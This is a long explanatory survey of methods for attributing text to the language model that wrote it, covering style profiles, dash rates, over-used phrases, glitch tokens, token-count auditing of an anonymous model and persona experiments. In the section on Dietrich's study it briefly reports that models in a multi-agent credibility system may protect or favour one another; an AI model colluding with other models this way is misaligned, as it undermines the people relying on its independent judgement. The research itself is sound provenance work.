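| GPT | Aphorisms, balanced antitheses, clipped dialogue | Curly quotation marks; no comma before "and" in a list; one-line paragraphs in stories | Points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details |
| Claude | Dry wit; clauses joined by repeated "and" or by no conjunction | Spaces around dashes | Charitable to opposing views; quiet endings |
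| Gemini | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers, clichés | Curly and straight quotation marks mixed | Invented sources and quotations in news; stock names for characters |

These profiles need some caution because a model's explanation may not match what produced its verdict, and its description of Claude's style may come from claims in its training data. However, three of the frontier models described the developers in largely the same terms, and a cue such as spaces around dashes is easy to check in the text. Several cues also depend on genre. The missing comma, for instance, appears in the detailed profile of GPT's news articles but not in the one of its stories.

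Models from different developers may also share a habit. All three of these frontier models detected Claude's dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two open models from other developers, and attributed at least 89% of those texts to Claude.

### Lists, bold text and dashes

The chat models of 2024 differed in how much formatting they used and which kinds. ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each numbered item and add headings. Claude wrote many answers with plain numbered or bulleted lists and no bold or headings. Gemini used far more italics than the others. Sun and colleagues found these differences by counting six kinds of markdown in each answer.

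Later models drop such formatting when told to. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write essays on ten everyday topics, once without restrictions and once with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown. Headings, bullet points and bold text disappeared from eleven of the models and almost disappeared from the twelfth. The instruction was less effective at removing em dashes. In a further experiment with four models, Freeburg added a third version of the prompt that also prohibited em dashes by name. The table gives the number of em dashes per thousand words.

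| Version of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 | 0.15 |
| No markdown, no em dashes | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 | 0.00 |

Without restrictions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 use dashes at fairly similar rates, so dashes would be weak evidence for telling them apart. When both are told to avoid markdown, GPT-4.1 uses more than forty times as many dashes as Claude Opus 4.6. The way a habit changes under an instruction can therefore identify a model better than the habit's usual rate, provided one knows the instruction.

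The samples are small, about 10,000 words per model and condition in the main experiment, and the rates vary between runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.43 em dashes per thousand words in the main experiment and 0.75 in the later test. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is too large to be explained by this variation, and it shows how quickly a profile of a developer's models can go out of date. Em dash rates also don't separate models from people. Freeburg counted between 0.33 and 17.12 per thousand words in eight published human essays, while two Llama models produced none.

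### Profiles of over-used phrases

All these comparisons set one model against another. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, instead compare each model with human writing. Their main aim is to remove phrases that models repeat too often, and for this they first need a list. They have a model write stories from prompts that people posted on Reddit, and for every word, pair of words and three-word sequence p they compute

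ρ(p) = (frequency of p in the model's stories) ÷ (frequency of p in human text)

The human frequencies for single words come from wordfreq, a public database of word counts, and those for longer sequences come from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. Paech and colleagues drop function words before counting sequences, so "her heart hammered against her ribs" counts as "heart hammered ribs". Gemma 3 12B used this sequence 1,192 times as often as people did.

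A profile consists of the 120 words, 40 word pairs and 40 three-word sequences with the highest ratios. Each must occur in answers to at least three prompts, which excludes character names that appear in only one story. Paech and colleagues also searched separately for sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" and found them up to 6.3 times as often in model output as in human writing.

To compare two models, they take the average difference between the ranks of the items on their lists. Suppose each list has only three words. Model A's order is "flickered", "murmured", "glint", model B's is the reverse, and model C's is "flickered", "glint", "murmured". Between A and B the ranks differ by 2, 0 and 2, an average of 1.33. Between A and C they differ by 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67, so a clustering program joins A and C first and then adds B. Repeating this for all the models produces a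 tree in which models from the same family tend to end up close together.

The ratio favours rare words. If people write a certain name once in a hundred million words and a model writes it once in a thousand, the ratio is 100,000. The word "the" might appear 50 times in a thousand words of human writing and 60 times in the model's, a ratio of only 1.2, which is too low for it to make the list. It would still be useful to a classifier, because it provides a little evidence in nearly every sentence, whereas most texts don't contain the rare name.

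Many of the over-used words also don't distinguish between models. "Flickered" was on the lists of 98.5% of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues compared, and "voice barely whisper" was on 68.7%. Some words may be on the lists because the baseline, wordfreq, covers general English. Fiction contains more "muttered" and "nodded" than general English does, whoever writes it. This inflates the ratios for single words but affects all models alike, so it distorts the clustering less. Paech and colleagues warn that the lists apply to creative writing and would differ for professional texts.

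Models also depart from human writing in different ways. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) includes a test with 2,500 documents each from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Vocabulary variety was the most useful feature for telling Gemini-3-Flash from human authors, but only the fourth most useful for GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.4-mini, the more useful features included the proportions of vowels and consonants and a readability score.

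### What a persona prompt leaves open

A typical persona prompt covers only some of these features. "You are a gruff pirate captain" sets the tone, vocabulary and subject matter, but not how often to use "of" or "but", the average sentence length, or when to use bold text or a comma before "and". Roytburg and Ippolito used fuller prompts for their simulated social network, each with a name, a short biography and up to five of the original agent's posts. One biography read "Agent economy analyst passionate about visibility strategies, platform economics, and trust dynamics", which specifies the subjects and some of the attitude. Rhythm and layout appear only in the sample posts, so the model has to infer them from a few hundred words.

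Which habits persist across personas depends on the prompt. Pirate speech replaces "you" with "ye" and "is" with "be", which changes pronouns and auxiliary verbs, the kinds of function words that Mosteller and Wallace distrusted. If an operator asks for short paragraphs without lists, Freeburg's results suggest that the lists will disappear, while less conspicuous habits such as the dash may remain, depending on the model.

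Some models may also adapt more to the context than others. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports that when models analysed political statements in assigned roles, Gemini's writing varied most from one statement to the next and was the hardest to attribute, while Claude and Mistral wrote more uniformly. Two models given the same pirate prompt may both write "arr" but still differ in how often they use "but" and whether they format a bread recipe as a numbered list.

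## What traces does the tokenizer leave?

The tokenizer is a separate program that cuts the prompt into tokens before the network processes it. Different model families cut the same prompt differently, and these differences leave traces that can be harder to disguise than word choice, layout and other features of style, which the network produces. The traces rarely show in ordinary text.

### How a tokenizer splits a word

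Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Before training the network, developers run a program that splits a large collection of text into single characters or bytes and counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, records this as a merge rule, and counts again with the new token as a unit. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from characters or bytes and applies the merge rules in the order the program recorded them.

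Take two invented tokenizers with very short lists of rules. "The" was especially common in the text from which tokenizer A learned, and "eat" in the text from which tokenizer B learned. They split "weather" as follows:

| Step | Rule in A | Result in A | Rule in B | Result in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | w e a t h e r | | w e a t h e r |
| 1 | t + h | w e a th e r | e + a | w ea t h e r |
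| 2 | th + e | w e a the r | ea + t | w eat h e r |
| 3 | e + a | w ea the r | h + e | w eat he r |
| 4 | the + r | w ea ther | he + r | w eat her |
| 5 | w + ea | wea ther | (none) | w eat her |

A produces two tokens and B produces three. The first rule in A joins the "t" to the "h", so "eat" can no longer form.

Real tokenizers differ for the same reason, and their vocabularies also vary in size. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Mistral 7B to 262,144 for Gemma 4. But different models can share a tokenizer. GPT-4o and o4-mini use the same one, and OpenAI's openly available *gpt-oss* models use an extended version with 201,088 tokens.

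The network receives a number for each token, not the letters in it. When the network generates text, software converts the chosen tokens back into letters, which removes the boundaries between tokens. A reader who sees "weather" in an essay can't tell whether the model wrote it in two tokens or three.

### Glitch tokens

BPE keeps the parts of every merge in the vocabulary, so Tokenizer A still contains "th" and "the" after it has learned "ther". Some of these parts hardly ever occur alone. For example, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the longer token "TheNitromeFan".

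Such a token causes trouble if it is also rare in the network's training text. Each token has an embedding, a vector that the network looks up whenever the token appears in a prompt. In many models, training changes this vector substantially only when the token appears, so the vector of an unseen token stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. It then carries almost no information about what the token stands for. Researchers call these tokens glitch tokens. A model may be unable to repeat one, or may mistake it for something else. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token.

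How common glitch tokens are depends on the definition. Land and Bartolo counted a token only if the model gave it less than 1% probability even when the prompt called for repeating it, and typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary qualified. Tang and colleagues also counted tokens that a model could repeat but not spell, or whose characters it miscounted, and found 12% to 20% across ten models. Since models also miscount the letters of familiar words, many tokens in this larger group are probably not under-trained.

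Glitch tokens can help identify a model's undisclosed tokenizer. In 2024, Mistral offered a "medium" model without publishing its weights, and Land and Bartolo found that the model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This was consistent with a leaked early version, which suggested that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2. They also found strings that caused errors in Claude 2.1 but not in any Claude 3 model, which is consistent with a change of tokenizer.

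The trace also depends on the network. GPT-J and Phi-2 are independent models that both use GPT-2's tokenizer. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in both but not in GPT-2, probably because their training data differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer. Not every strange reply comes from a glitch token. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, for a case in Claude Opus 5. Hruss, however, describes a message that consisted of three common words, "see the below", and a dash, after which Claude apparently supplied the missing text itself.

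A glitch token shows in ordinary prose only if the subject requires it, and a reader would probably take the result for a factual mistake. A persona can't change how the tokenizer splits a given string or which embedding the network looks up, so the gap in the network's knowledge should remain. The persona could affect whether the gap shows, for instance if the character refuses to repeat strings. Neither study compared personas, and no published experiment appears to have done so. A model's operator can hide the trace more reliably. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, without changing the weights, by replacing them in the prompt with other tokens that spell the same text.

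### One-word answers to trivial questions

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5's answers clustered on 47 and Llama 3.3's on 53. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually thirty times each. The questions also included requests for a random city, a favourite colour and the result of a coin flip. Collecting all the answers cost about $34.

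To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2

P and Q are the two models' shares of each answer, and H is entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly the answers spread. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. Suppose one model always answers 42 and the other answers 42 and 47 equally often. Their entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. In the average of the two distributions, 42 has a share of three-quarters and the entropy is 0.81, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

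The median divergence, averaged over all questions and languages, was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. This gap allows a fairly good test of whether a service runs the model it advertises. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. Divergence is less reliable for identifying a model's family. The most similar other model belonged to the same family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance.

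The tokenizer contributes only part of this fingerprint. Bruckner attributes the answers to the tokenizer, the training text, post-training and the software that samples the tokens, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Post-training can hide a model's origin. Nvidia derived one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

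The fingerprint is how often a model gives each answer when asked the same question many times, so it isn't visible in an ordinary essay, which contains at most one answer. Gemini's habit of giving fictional characters stock names may be related, and it is visible in prose.

A persona could easily change these answers, since the network computes them from the whole context. A model playing a pirate, for example, might well choose black over blue. No one seems to have tested how large this effect is. Bruckner gave every model the same system prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, and left testing reworded questions to future work. The four languages don't fill that gap, because Bruckner compared only answers in the same language.

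### Token counts and an anonymous model

Companies charge for language models by the token, so the interface through which programs send prompts usually reports how many tokens a prompt contained. If a service adds a fixed hidden system prompt s to each user's text u, the reported count is

count(u) = T(s) + T(u)

where T is the number of tokens. This assumes that the service reports honestly and that no token spans the join between s and u. For two services with the same tokenizer, T(u) cancels out, and their counts differ by the same amount for every text.

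Suppose an anonymous service uses tokenizer A from the earlier example with a hidden prompt of 75 tokens. An investigator compares it with two known services that have no hidden prompt:

| Text | Anonymous service | Service with A | Service with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather | 77 | 2 | 3 |
| there | 77 | 2 | 3 |
| heater | 80 | 5 | 4 |

The difference from A is always 75. The difference from B is also constant for the first two words, at 74, but rises to 76 for "heater". An investigator who had tested only the first two words could not have chosen between A and B.

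This problem came up in a real case. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, without the name of its developer. Users made about 300 attempts to get it to identify itself, and none produced a credible answer. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, investigated it in four stages:

1. Recover the settings that the platform listed at launch, such as the maximum prompt length, from archived web pages.
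2. Compare these settings with the platform's catalogue. Two of them narrowed 422 models down to six.
3. Compare token counts with those of candidate models, on long texts as well as short ones.
4. Check the result against behaviour, such as whether the model can handle images.

Ox Alpha's counts were exactly 75 tokens higher than those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on every text that gave stable readings. Ox Alpha's counts also differed from those of Step 3.7 Flash, an unrelated model, by a constant 75 on short questions, but by 69 to 77 on the full set. On 23 August, the evidence pointed to the GLM-5.3 line. The token counts fit GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 equally well, so the choice between them depended on the listed settings. Three days later, Zhipu AI announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a new architecture but uses its predecessors' tokenizer.

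Ox Alpha is the only model that Xi identified this way before its developer did, and Xi didn't publish a timestamped prediction beforehand. The token test also misidentified a Kimi model as GLM when Xi ran it under GLM's name and falsified the reported counts. Only the model's answers to questions about its identity revealed the substitution.

### Why token counts don't establish lineage

In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether token counts can show that two models belong to the same family. Chen sent the same 30 texts to both models in each pair, found the most common difference between their counts, and scored the pair by the share of texts with that difference. In the invented example, the anonymous service and the service with B would score 2 out of 3, or 0.67.

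Chen used twelve pairs to choose a threshold and kept another twelve for the test. In the first twelve, every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and every mixed pair at most 0.53, so Chen set the threshold at 0.725. Only six of the test pairs could be scored, mainly because the platform limited the number of requests or Gemini's replies came without token counts. The method correctly rejected both mixed pairs but recognised only two of the four same-family pairs. It missed the pair of Qwen 3.8 versions, which scored 0.54, and the pair of DeepSeek V4 versions, which scored 0.43.

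Four pairs are too few for a reliable error rate, and Chen estimates that the method would recognise between 15% and 85% of related pairs. But two clear misses show that related models don't always have matching counts. Chen couldn't determine the cause, which might be a new tokenizer, a different template around the user's text or a different way of counting.

Matching counts don't prove a common origin either, since GPT-J and Phi-2 share GPT-2's tokenizer without descending from GPT-2. Even among related models, the tokenizer can point to the wrong parent. DeepSeek made one of its smaller reasoning models by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) report that choosing its parent by tokenizer family and size leads to the wrong model. They found the right one by comparing the tokens each candidate ranked as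 most likely to come next after 250 prompts. But the true parent came first for only one of the five models they tested, although it was always among the top two.

Nobody can read a prompt's token count off the finished prose, because it comes from the interface. Where it is available, it is the trace that role-play can affect least. The tokenizer fixes it before the network runs, so nothing the network computes can alter it. A system prompt for a pirate adds its own length to every count, but it adds the same number each time, so the differences between texts stay constant. (The length of the reply is another matter, since a talkative pirate uses more tokens than a terse one.)

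This follows from the arithmetic, but neither Xi nor Chen tested it by varying the persona. Ox Alpha comes closest to a test. The anonymous version would not identify itself, while the public version, asked the same questions, identified itself as GLM. Their token counts still differed by exactly 75 on all four texts Xi compared.

Token counts depend only on the tokenizer and the template, so role-play doesn't change them, but they also can't be used to judge a model's character. If a developer retrained a model to comply with every harmful request but kept the tokenizer and the template, the counts would stay the same.

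## Does the fingerprint survive when the model plays a role?

A persona can change any word a model writes, though not its tokenizer, so how much of a stylistic fingerprint survives has to be measured experimentally. In the ideal experiment, several models would answer the same questions at similar length under many personas. A classifier would train on some of the personas, then try to identify the models when they speak as the others. Several studies from 2026 carry out parts of this design.

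### What the ideal test requires

The training texts must not include the test personas, because only a test on a new persona shows whether a classifier fails on roles it hasn't seen. In the harder version of the earlier example, model A used the word "but" 12 times per thousand words as itself, 8 times as the pirate and 16 times as the doctor, while model B's rates were 3, 1 and 10. A classifier that trains on all three personas can learn to recognise the doctor by his talk of fermentation and apply a higher cut-off to him, such as 13. It then identifies both models every time, but only because it has a separate rule for each role. A classifier that trains without the doctor will put its cut-off between 3 and 8, and will attribute B's doctor to A.

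The questions have to stay the same as well. If a classifier trains on a default assistant's answers about cooking and then fails on a pirate's answers about navigation, either the persona or the topic could be responsible. Four combinations separate their effects:

| | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar personas | Starting accuracy | Effect of the topics |
| New personas | Effect of the personas | Effect of both |

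Length can distort the result in two ways. A terse persona would lower accuracy even if the model kept all its habits. And if one model writes longer answers than another under every persona, a classifier can identify it by length alone.

Researchers also need to check that the models adopted their personas, because a classifier could easily recognise a model that had mostly kept its usual voice. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept its own voice when asked to play Voldemort.

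The number of personas tested matters more than the number of texts. Suppose a fingerprint fails under 78% of all personas. It would still work with two randomly picked personas about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Success with two personas is therefore weak evidence about personas in general, even with thousands of texts from each. Success with 43 randomly picked personas would be much stronger evidence, because even a fingerprint that fails under only about 7% of personas would pass that test just one time in twenty.

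### Two occupations and five model families

Ko and colleagues, who developed ATLAS, the method that compares likelihoods, also built MAABench, a collection of texts for testing attribution when writing conditions change. They had one model each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families write news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. For each text, all five models received the same few details, such as a headline or a product's name and rating. A neutral system prompt specified 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without markdown. The classifiers trained on nearly 30,000 of these texts per family.

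Ko and colleagues used the system prompt to assign the same models a persona. The models wrote patent abstracts as "a patent specialist" and forum questions as "a member of an online Q&A community". Another test kept the original prompt and kinds of text but used three later releases from each family, and a final test combined both changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ATLAS and for the fine-tuned encoder of Sun and colleagues; guessing would score 20%.

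| Test texts | ATLAS | Encoder of Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Persona prompt and new kinds of text | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Later releases of the models | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Both changes | 74.3 | 65.3 |

With the original models, the persona prompt and the new kinds of text together lowered ATLAS's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Its errors rose from about 3 in 1,000 texts to 20, and the encoder's from about 4 to 50. ATLAS still recognised more than 97% of each family's texts. These results support the claim that the source remains recoverable, but they don't show that accuracy stays constant.

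Some other methods Ko and colleagues tested suggest that certain features did shift. One method reduces each text to eight averages, such as how predictable its words are to a language model. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 58.1%, so these averages evidently changed enough to make the models harder to tell apart. The new kinds of text may be the cause, since patent abstracts and forum questions probably differ in predictability no matter who writes them.

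MAABench covers only two of the four combinations of persona and topic, because it always changes the kind of text when it adds the persona prompt. This hardly affects the conclusion for the original models. Unless patents and forum questions made those models easier to tell apart, the persona prompt alone can't have made them any harder to tell apart than the two changes did together.

Moving to later releases of the models lowered ATLAS's accuracy by 15 points, far more than the persona prompt and new kinds of text did. On the later releases, those changes lowered accuracy by a further ten points, which is more than they did on the original models. A likely reason is that texts by the original models contain more evidence than ATLAS needs to identify the source model. ATLAS can lose some of that evidence and still be correct, but once an update has removed much of it, any further loss causes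 errors.

Most of these errors were texts wrongly attributed to Claude. ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the texts by later Gemini models to Claude under the original prompt, and 52.5% under the persona prompt. Because of the missing combinations, the results can't show how much of this increase comes from the personas and how much from the patents and forum questions.

Each persona is only an occupation or a membership, with no biography, temperament or manner of speaking, and the prompt told the models to write "as you naturally would". A request for a named author's style would be a much harder test. Ko and colleagues filtered the texts by length and by their share of alphabetic words, but not by whether they were in character. The 98.0% is a precise estimate for the two personas tested, patent specialists and forum members, but a poor guide to characters such as pirates or villains.

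All the prompts in MAABench prohibited markdown, so classifiers couldn't use headings or bold text. This makes the test harder, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether formatting habits survive a persona. The prompts controlled length only loosely. Claude's texts averaged 199 words and Mistral's 162, so length may have helped the classifiers.

Whether a source is recoverable also depends on the classifier. Ko and colleagues trained two versions of ATLAS on 10,000 texts per family, one using a language model with 0.5 billion weights and the other using the usual 7 billion. The persona prompt and new kinds of text lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 88.2% with the small model, but only from 99.6% to 97.6% with the large one. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' encoder depended heavily on the amount of training text, and fell from 95.4% to 82.0% with 1,000 texts per family. A better classifier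 may therefore find a fingerprint under a persona when another classifier fails to.

### One role for every model

In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Juergen Dietrich tested whether models remain identifiable when they all play the same role. The study builds on a system in which several language models assess the credibility of political statements. Other researchers had found that models may protect or favour one another, so Dietrich had earlier proposed removing the models' names from the prompts. He then assumed that style would be only a weak clue to the source of short texts written for a fixed role.

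Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 political statements five times under the same analytical system prompt. Texts by Qwen and Llama models made up a fifth class, labelled "unknown". Dietrich fine-tuned T5-base, a small language model with 220 million weights, on analyses of 44 statements and tested it on the analyses of the other 11. He repeated this with different statements held out until he had used all 55 for testing.

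The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.991. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct. On 24 entirely new statements, macro-F1 was 0.978, with scores ranging from 0.945 for Gemini to 1.000 for Claude and Mistral. When Dietrich tested on held-out statements from the original 55, about 440 training texts were enough to reach 0.977. The "unknown" class is easier to identify than its name suggests, because the classifier trained on texts by the same Qwen and Llama models that appeared in the test.

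A shared role therefore doesn't hide the source model, contrary to Dietrich's earlier assumption. The study shows that the fingerprint carries over to new statements within one role, which supports the idea that the source can be identified across a range of topics. But because the role was the same in training and testing, the study doesn't test whether the fingerprint carries over from one role to another.

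Results within one role may not hold in another. Dietrich notes that GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". This helps identify the model when it plays an analyst of political claims, but the phrase would be unlikely to appear in a pirate's explanation of why bread rises. A classifier can score almost perfectly with the help of such phrases, and you can't tell from the score how many of its clues depend on the role.

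Dietrich also asked two language models to name the source of each text without training them for the task. Choosing among four names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. (Dietrich gives the chance level as 20%, which would apply to five names.) Llama 3.3 70B judged only about 200 texts and scored between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples in the prompt, Claude reached 99.6%. Llama improved much less, to either 38.7% or 47.3% (Dietrich reports both figures). The texts contained enough evidence to identify their sources, but Llama made little use of it.

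Dietrich sees tentative evidence that Claude recognises its own writing, because it correctly named the source of 79.1% of its own texts but only 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's. However, it did even better on Gemini's texts (96.9%). Dietrich had found earlier that Gemini models may mention that Google trained them, which might explain part of that figure.

### Social-media posts and stories

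Roytburg and Ippolito identified the model with 92% accuracy in their social-network simulation, which used 43 fuller personas. To check that the personas had an effect, they trained a separate persona classifier on each of the five models' posts, and every classifier recovered the persona far more often than chance. Gemma and Magistral, a Mistral model, expressed their personas most distinctly, and Qwen least. The models therefore can't have been identifiable simply because they ignored their personas and wrote in their default voices.

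How well this tests the fingerprint on new personas depends on how Roytburg and Ippolito split the posts. When they trained a classifier to identify personas across all models, they used four-fifths of the posts for training and the remaining fifth for testing, rotating which fifth they held out. Each persona's posts had to appear in both sets, because a classifier can't name a persona it wasn't trained on. They describe this as a repetition of their experiment on identifying models. If they split the posts the same way in that experiment, the model classifier had trained on every persona in the test and could have learned a separate rule for each. Training it on 34 personas and testing it on the other nine would show whether the fingerprint carries over to new ones.

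The 92% result is therefore good evidence that the source model can be identified. But if the classifier was trained on the personas used to test it, the result is less informative about new personas than MAABench is, even though MAABench used weaker prompts.

Fiction might offer more evidence, because a story can contain several voices. *StoryScope* (2026) includes a test with six sources, five of them models and the sixth human authors. A classifier that used only narrative features, such as how far events escalate, reached a macro-F1 of 68.4%, against 16.7% by chance. Adding stylistic features raised this to 77.3%. A new narrator might change a model's vocabulary more than its plotting, so narrative features could be useful in a persona test. *StoryScope* did not test this, because it compared stories from different sources, not the same model's stories under different personas.

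Desai and colleagues reused 25 of *StoryScope*'s prompts to test how well frontier models identify a text's source. This approach would suit a persona test because the models need no training texts for the task, so they can't learn a separate rule for each test persona. However, both studies attributed whole stories, which mix the narrator's voice with the characters'. Attributing each character's dialogue separately would be closer to a persona test. A researcher could then train a classifier on the heroes' lines and test it on the villains'.

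### Does any feature keep a constant level?

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) measured the same features under different personas, using encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory.

Saeed and Razniewski gave the models three editorial personas. The neutral persona had to prefer evidence and acknowledge uncertainty, the left-leaning one had to highlight inequality and marginalised perspectives, and the conservative one had to emphasise institutions and tradition. For each model and topic, they picked 30 subjects that the model had covered under all three personas and compared pairs of its articles on the same subject that differed only in persona.

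The personas changed the content in the expected directions. In articles about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning persona used words from a list that includes "exploitation" and "plunder" 3.5 times per thousand words, compared with 2.1 for the conservative persona. The conservative persona made more use of a list that includes "development" and "trade", at 3.8 per thousand compared with 2.4. In articles about the US civil rights movement, the left-leaning persona mentioned Malcolm X more often, and the conservative persona mentioned Abraham Lincoln more often. Factual accuracy changed little between personas, with the share of correct claims differing by at most 3.6 percentage points among claims that the evidence could settle.

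The vocabulary changed more on some topics than on others. Saeed and Razniewski found 37 statistically significant shifts across three historical topics, but only one in articles about quantum physics, where they made fewer comparisons. A political persona has little to change in an article about physics, so almost any style would look constant there. The same may be true when a model writes a patent abstract as a patent specialist.

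They also compared the articles' structure and wording. The table shows the range of average scores across pairs of personas for two of the models. The first two rows give the number of items two articles share, divided by the number of distinct items across the two.

| Measure | gpt-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Section headings in common | 0.02–0.06 | 0.77–0.98 |
| Three-word sequences in common | 0.04–0.11 | 0.12–0.17 |
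| Similarity of function words (cosine) | 0.96–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |

Phrasing varied widely for both models. gpt-5-mini wrote almost entirely new headings for each persona, while Llama mostly reused its headings. Some of gpt-5-mini's variation may be unrelated to the personas, because each persona wrote only one article per subject and the comparison can't show how much the headings would change if the same persona wrote the article again.

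Still, this contrast could help identify the source, much as with Freeburg's em dashes. Someone with a left-leaning and a conservative article on the same subject could guess from their headings which of the two models wrote both, even if neither outline was distinctive by itself.

The last row looks like evidence for a constant level, and Saeed and Razniewski conclude from it that the function-word fingerprint survives the change of persona. They counted how often each of 100 function words occurs in two articles and computed the cosine similarity of the counts:

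cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here the a's are the word counts in one article and the b's are the counts in the other. The cosine is 1 if the words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the articles share none of them. Because the formula multiplies and squares the counts, a few very common words dominate the result. Any two English texts use "the", "of" and "and" often, so they will score high whoever wrote them.

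The table shows invented rates per thousand words for two different models.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 45 |
| of | 30 | 30 |
| and | 28 | 30 |
| to | 25 | 25 |
| in | 20 | 18 |
| but | 12 | 3 |

Model B uses "the" 25% less often than model A, and "but" 75% less often. A classifier could easily tell the two apart, given reasonably long texts. Yet their cosine is 5,461 ÷ 5,556, or 0.98, as high as any figure in the persona comparison. The word "upon", which helped most visibly in the Federalist dispute, would affect the cosine even less. If two texts both had A's rates for these six words, but one used "upon" at Hamilton's rate and the other at Madison's, their cosine would be 0.999.

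Saeed and Razniewski report the cosine only for pairs of articles by the same model, although they had three models write under all three personas. This leaves out a baseline, the cosine between articles by different models on the same subject under the same persona. If that baseline were 0.85, a score of 0.97 across personas would mean that function words depend much more on the model than on the persona. If it were also 0.97, the measure couldn't distinguish the models, and its stability would be no evidence of a fingerprint.

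Dietrich's data show that average similarity can be a poor guide to whether models can be identified. He computed cosines from TF-IDF scores, which give less weight to common words and so produce much lower values. Analyses of different statements by the same model had an average cosine of 0.104, and analyses by different models averaged 0.082. Despite this small difference, the trained classifier told the models apart almost perfectly.

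*LLMpedia* also kept much of the style fixed across personas. Its system prompt specified the length, headings and wiki formatting, and required "professional, neutral paragraphs" from every persona. Left-leaning and conservative encyclopedia editors have little reason to use "of" and "but" at different rates, though a pirate might. The results are compatible with function words keeping constant rates across three editorial stances in one genre, but they don't establish this, because a high cosine similarity can hide large changes in individual words.

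A better test would compare the rate of each function word separately, and Saeed and Razniewski's articles would be enough for the common ones. Thirty articles of about 800 words contain 24,000 words. A word with a rate of 12 per thousand would occur about 288 times in them, give or take 17, if its occurrences are independent. The estimated rate would then be accurate to about 0.7 per thousand, and the difference between two personas to about 1. A shift from 12 to 16 would stand out, but detecting a shift from 12 to 13 would take at least four times as many articles.

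## Can a model be made to write in someone else's style?

Most persona prompts name a character without specifying its style in detail. If a model's fingerprint survives such a prompt, the model may be unable to write any other way, or it may be using its default style because the prompt didn't ask for another. Stronger interventions help to distinguish between these explanations. Users can describe the style they want, supply samples of it or forbid certain words, and developers can retrain the model.

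### Naming a character or describing a style

In *Back in Style* (2026), Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues had language models play customers contacting a company's automated service agent. They wrote two prompts for each of eight personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. The label prompt gave adjectives, a short description and a few typical phrases. The style prompt set a level of none, low, medium or high for each of eight language features, including hedging, politeness, filler words and capital letters. It also contained rules to counteract the usual assistant voice.

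The researchers measured how separable the personas were by counting short sequences of letters in the customer's side of each conversation and comparing every pair of conversations. Their score (the AUC, or area under the curve) is the probability that two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. It should be 0.5 if the personas are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. They measured adherence by ranking the personas twice, first by how much of a feature the style prompt called for and then by how much of it the model used. Adherence is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

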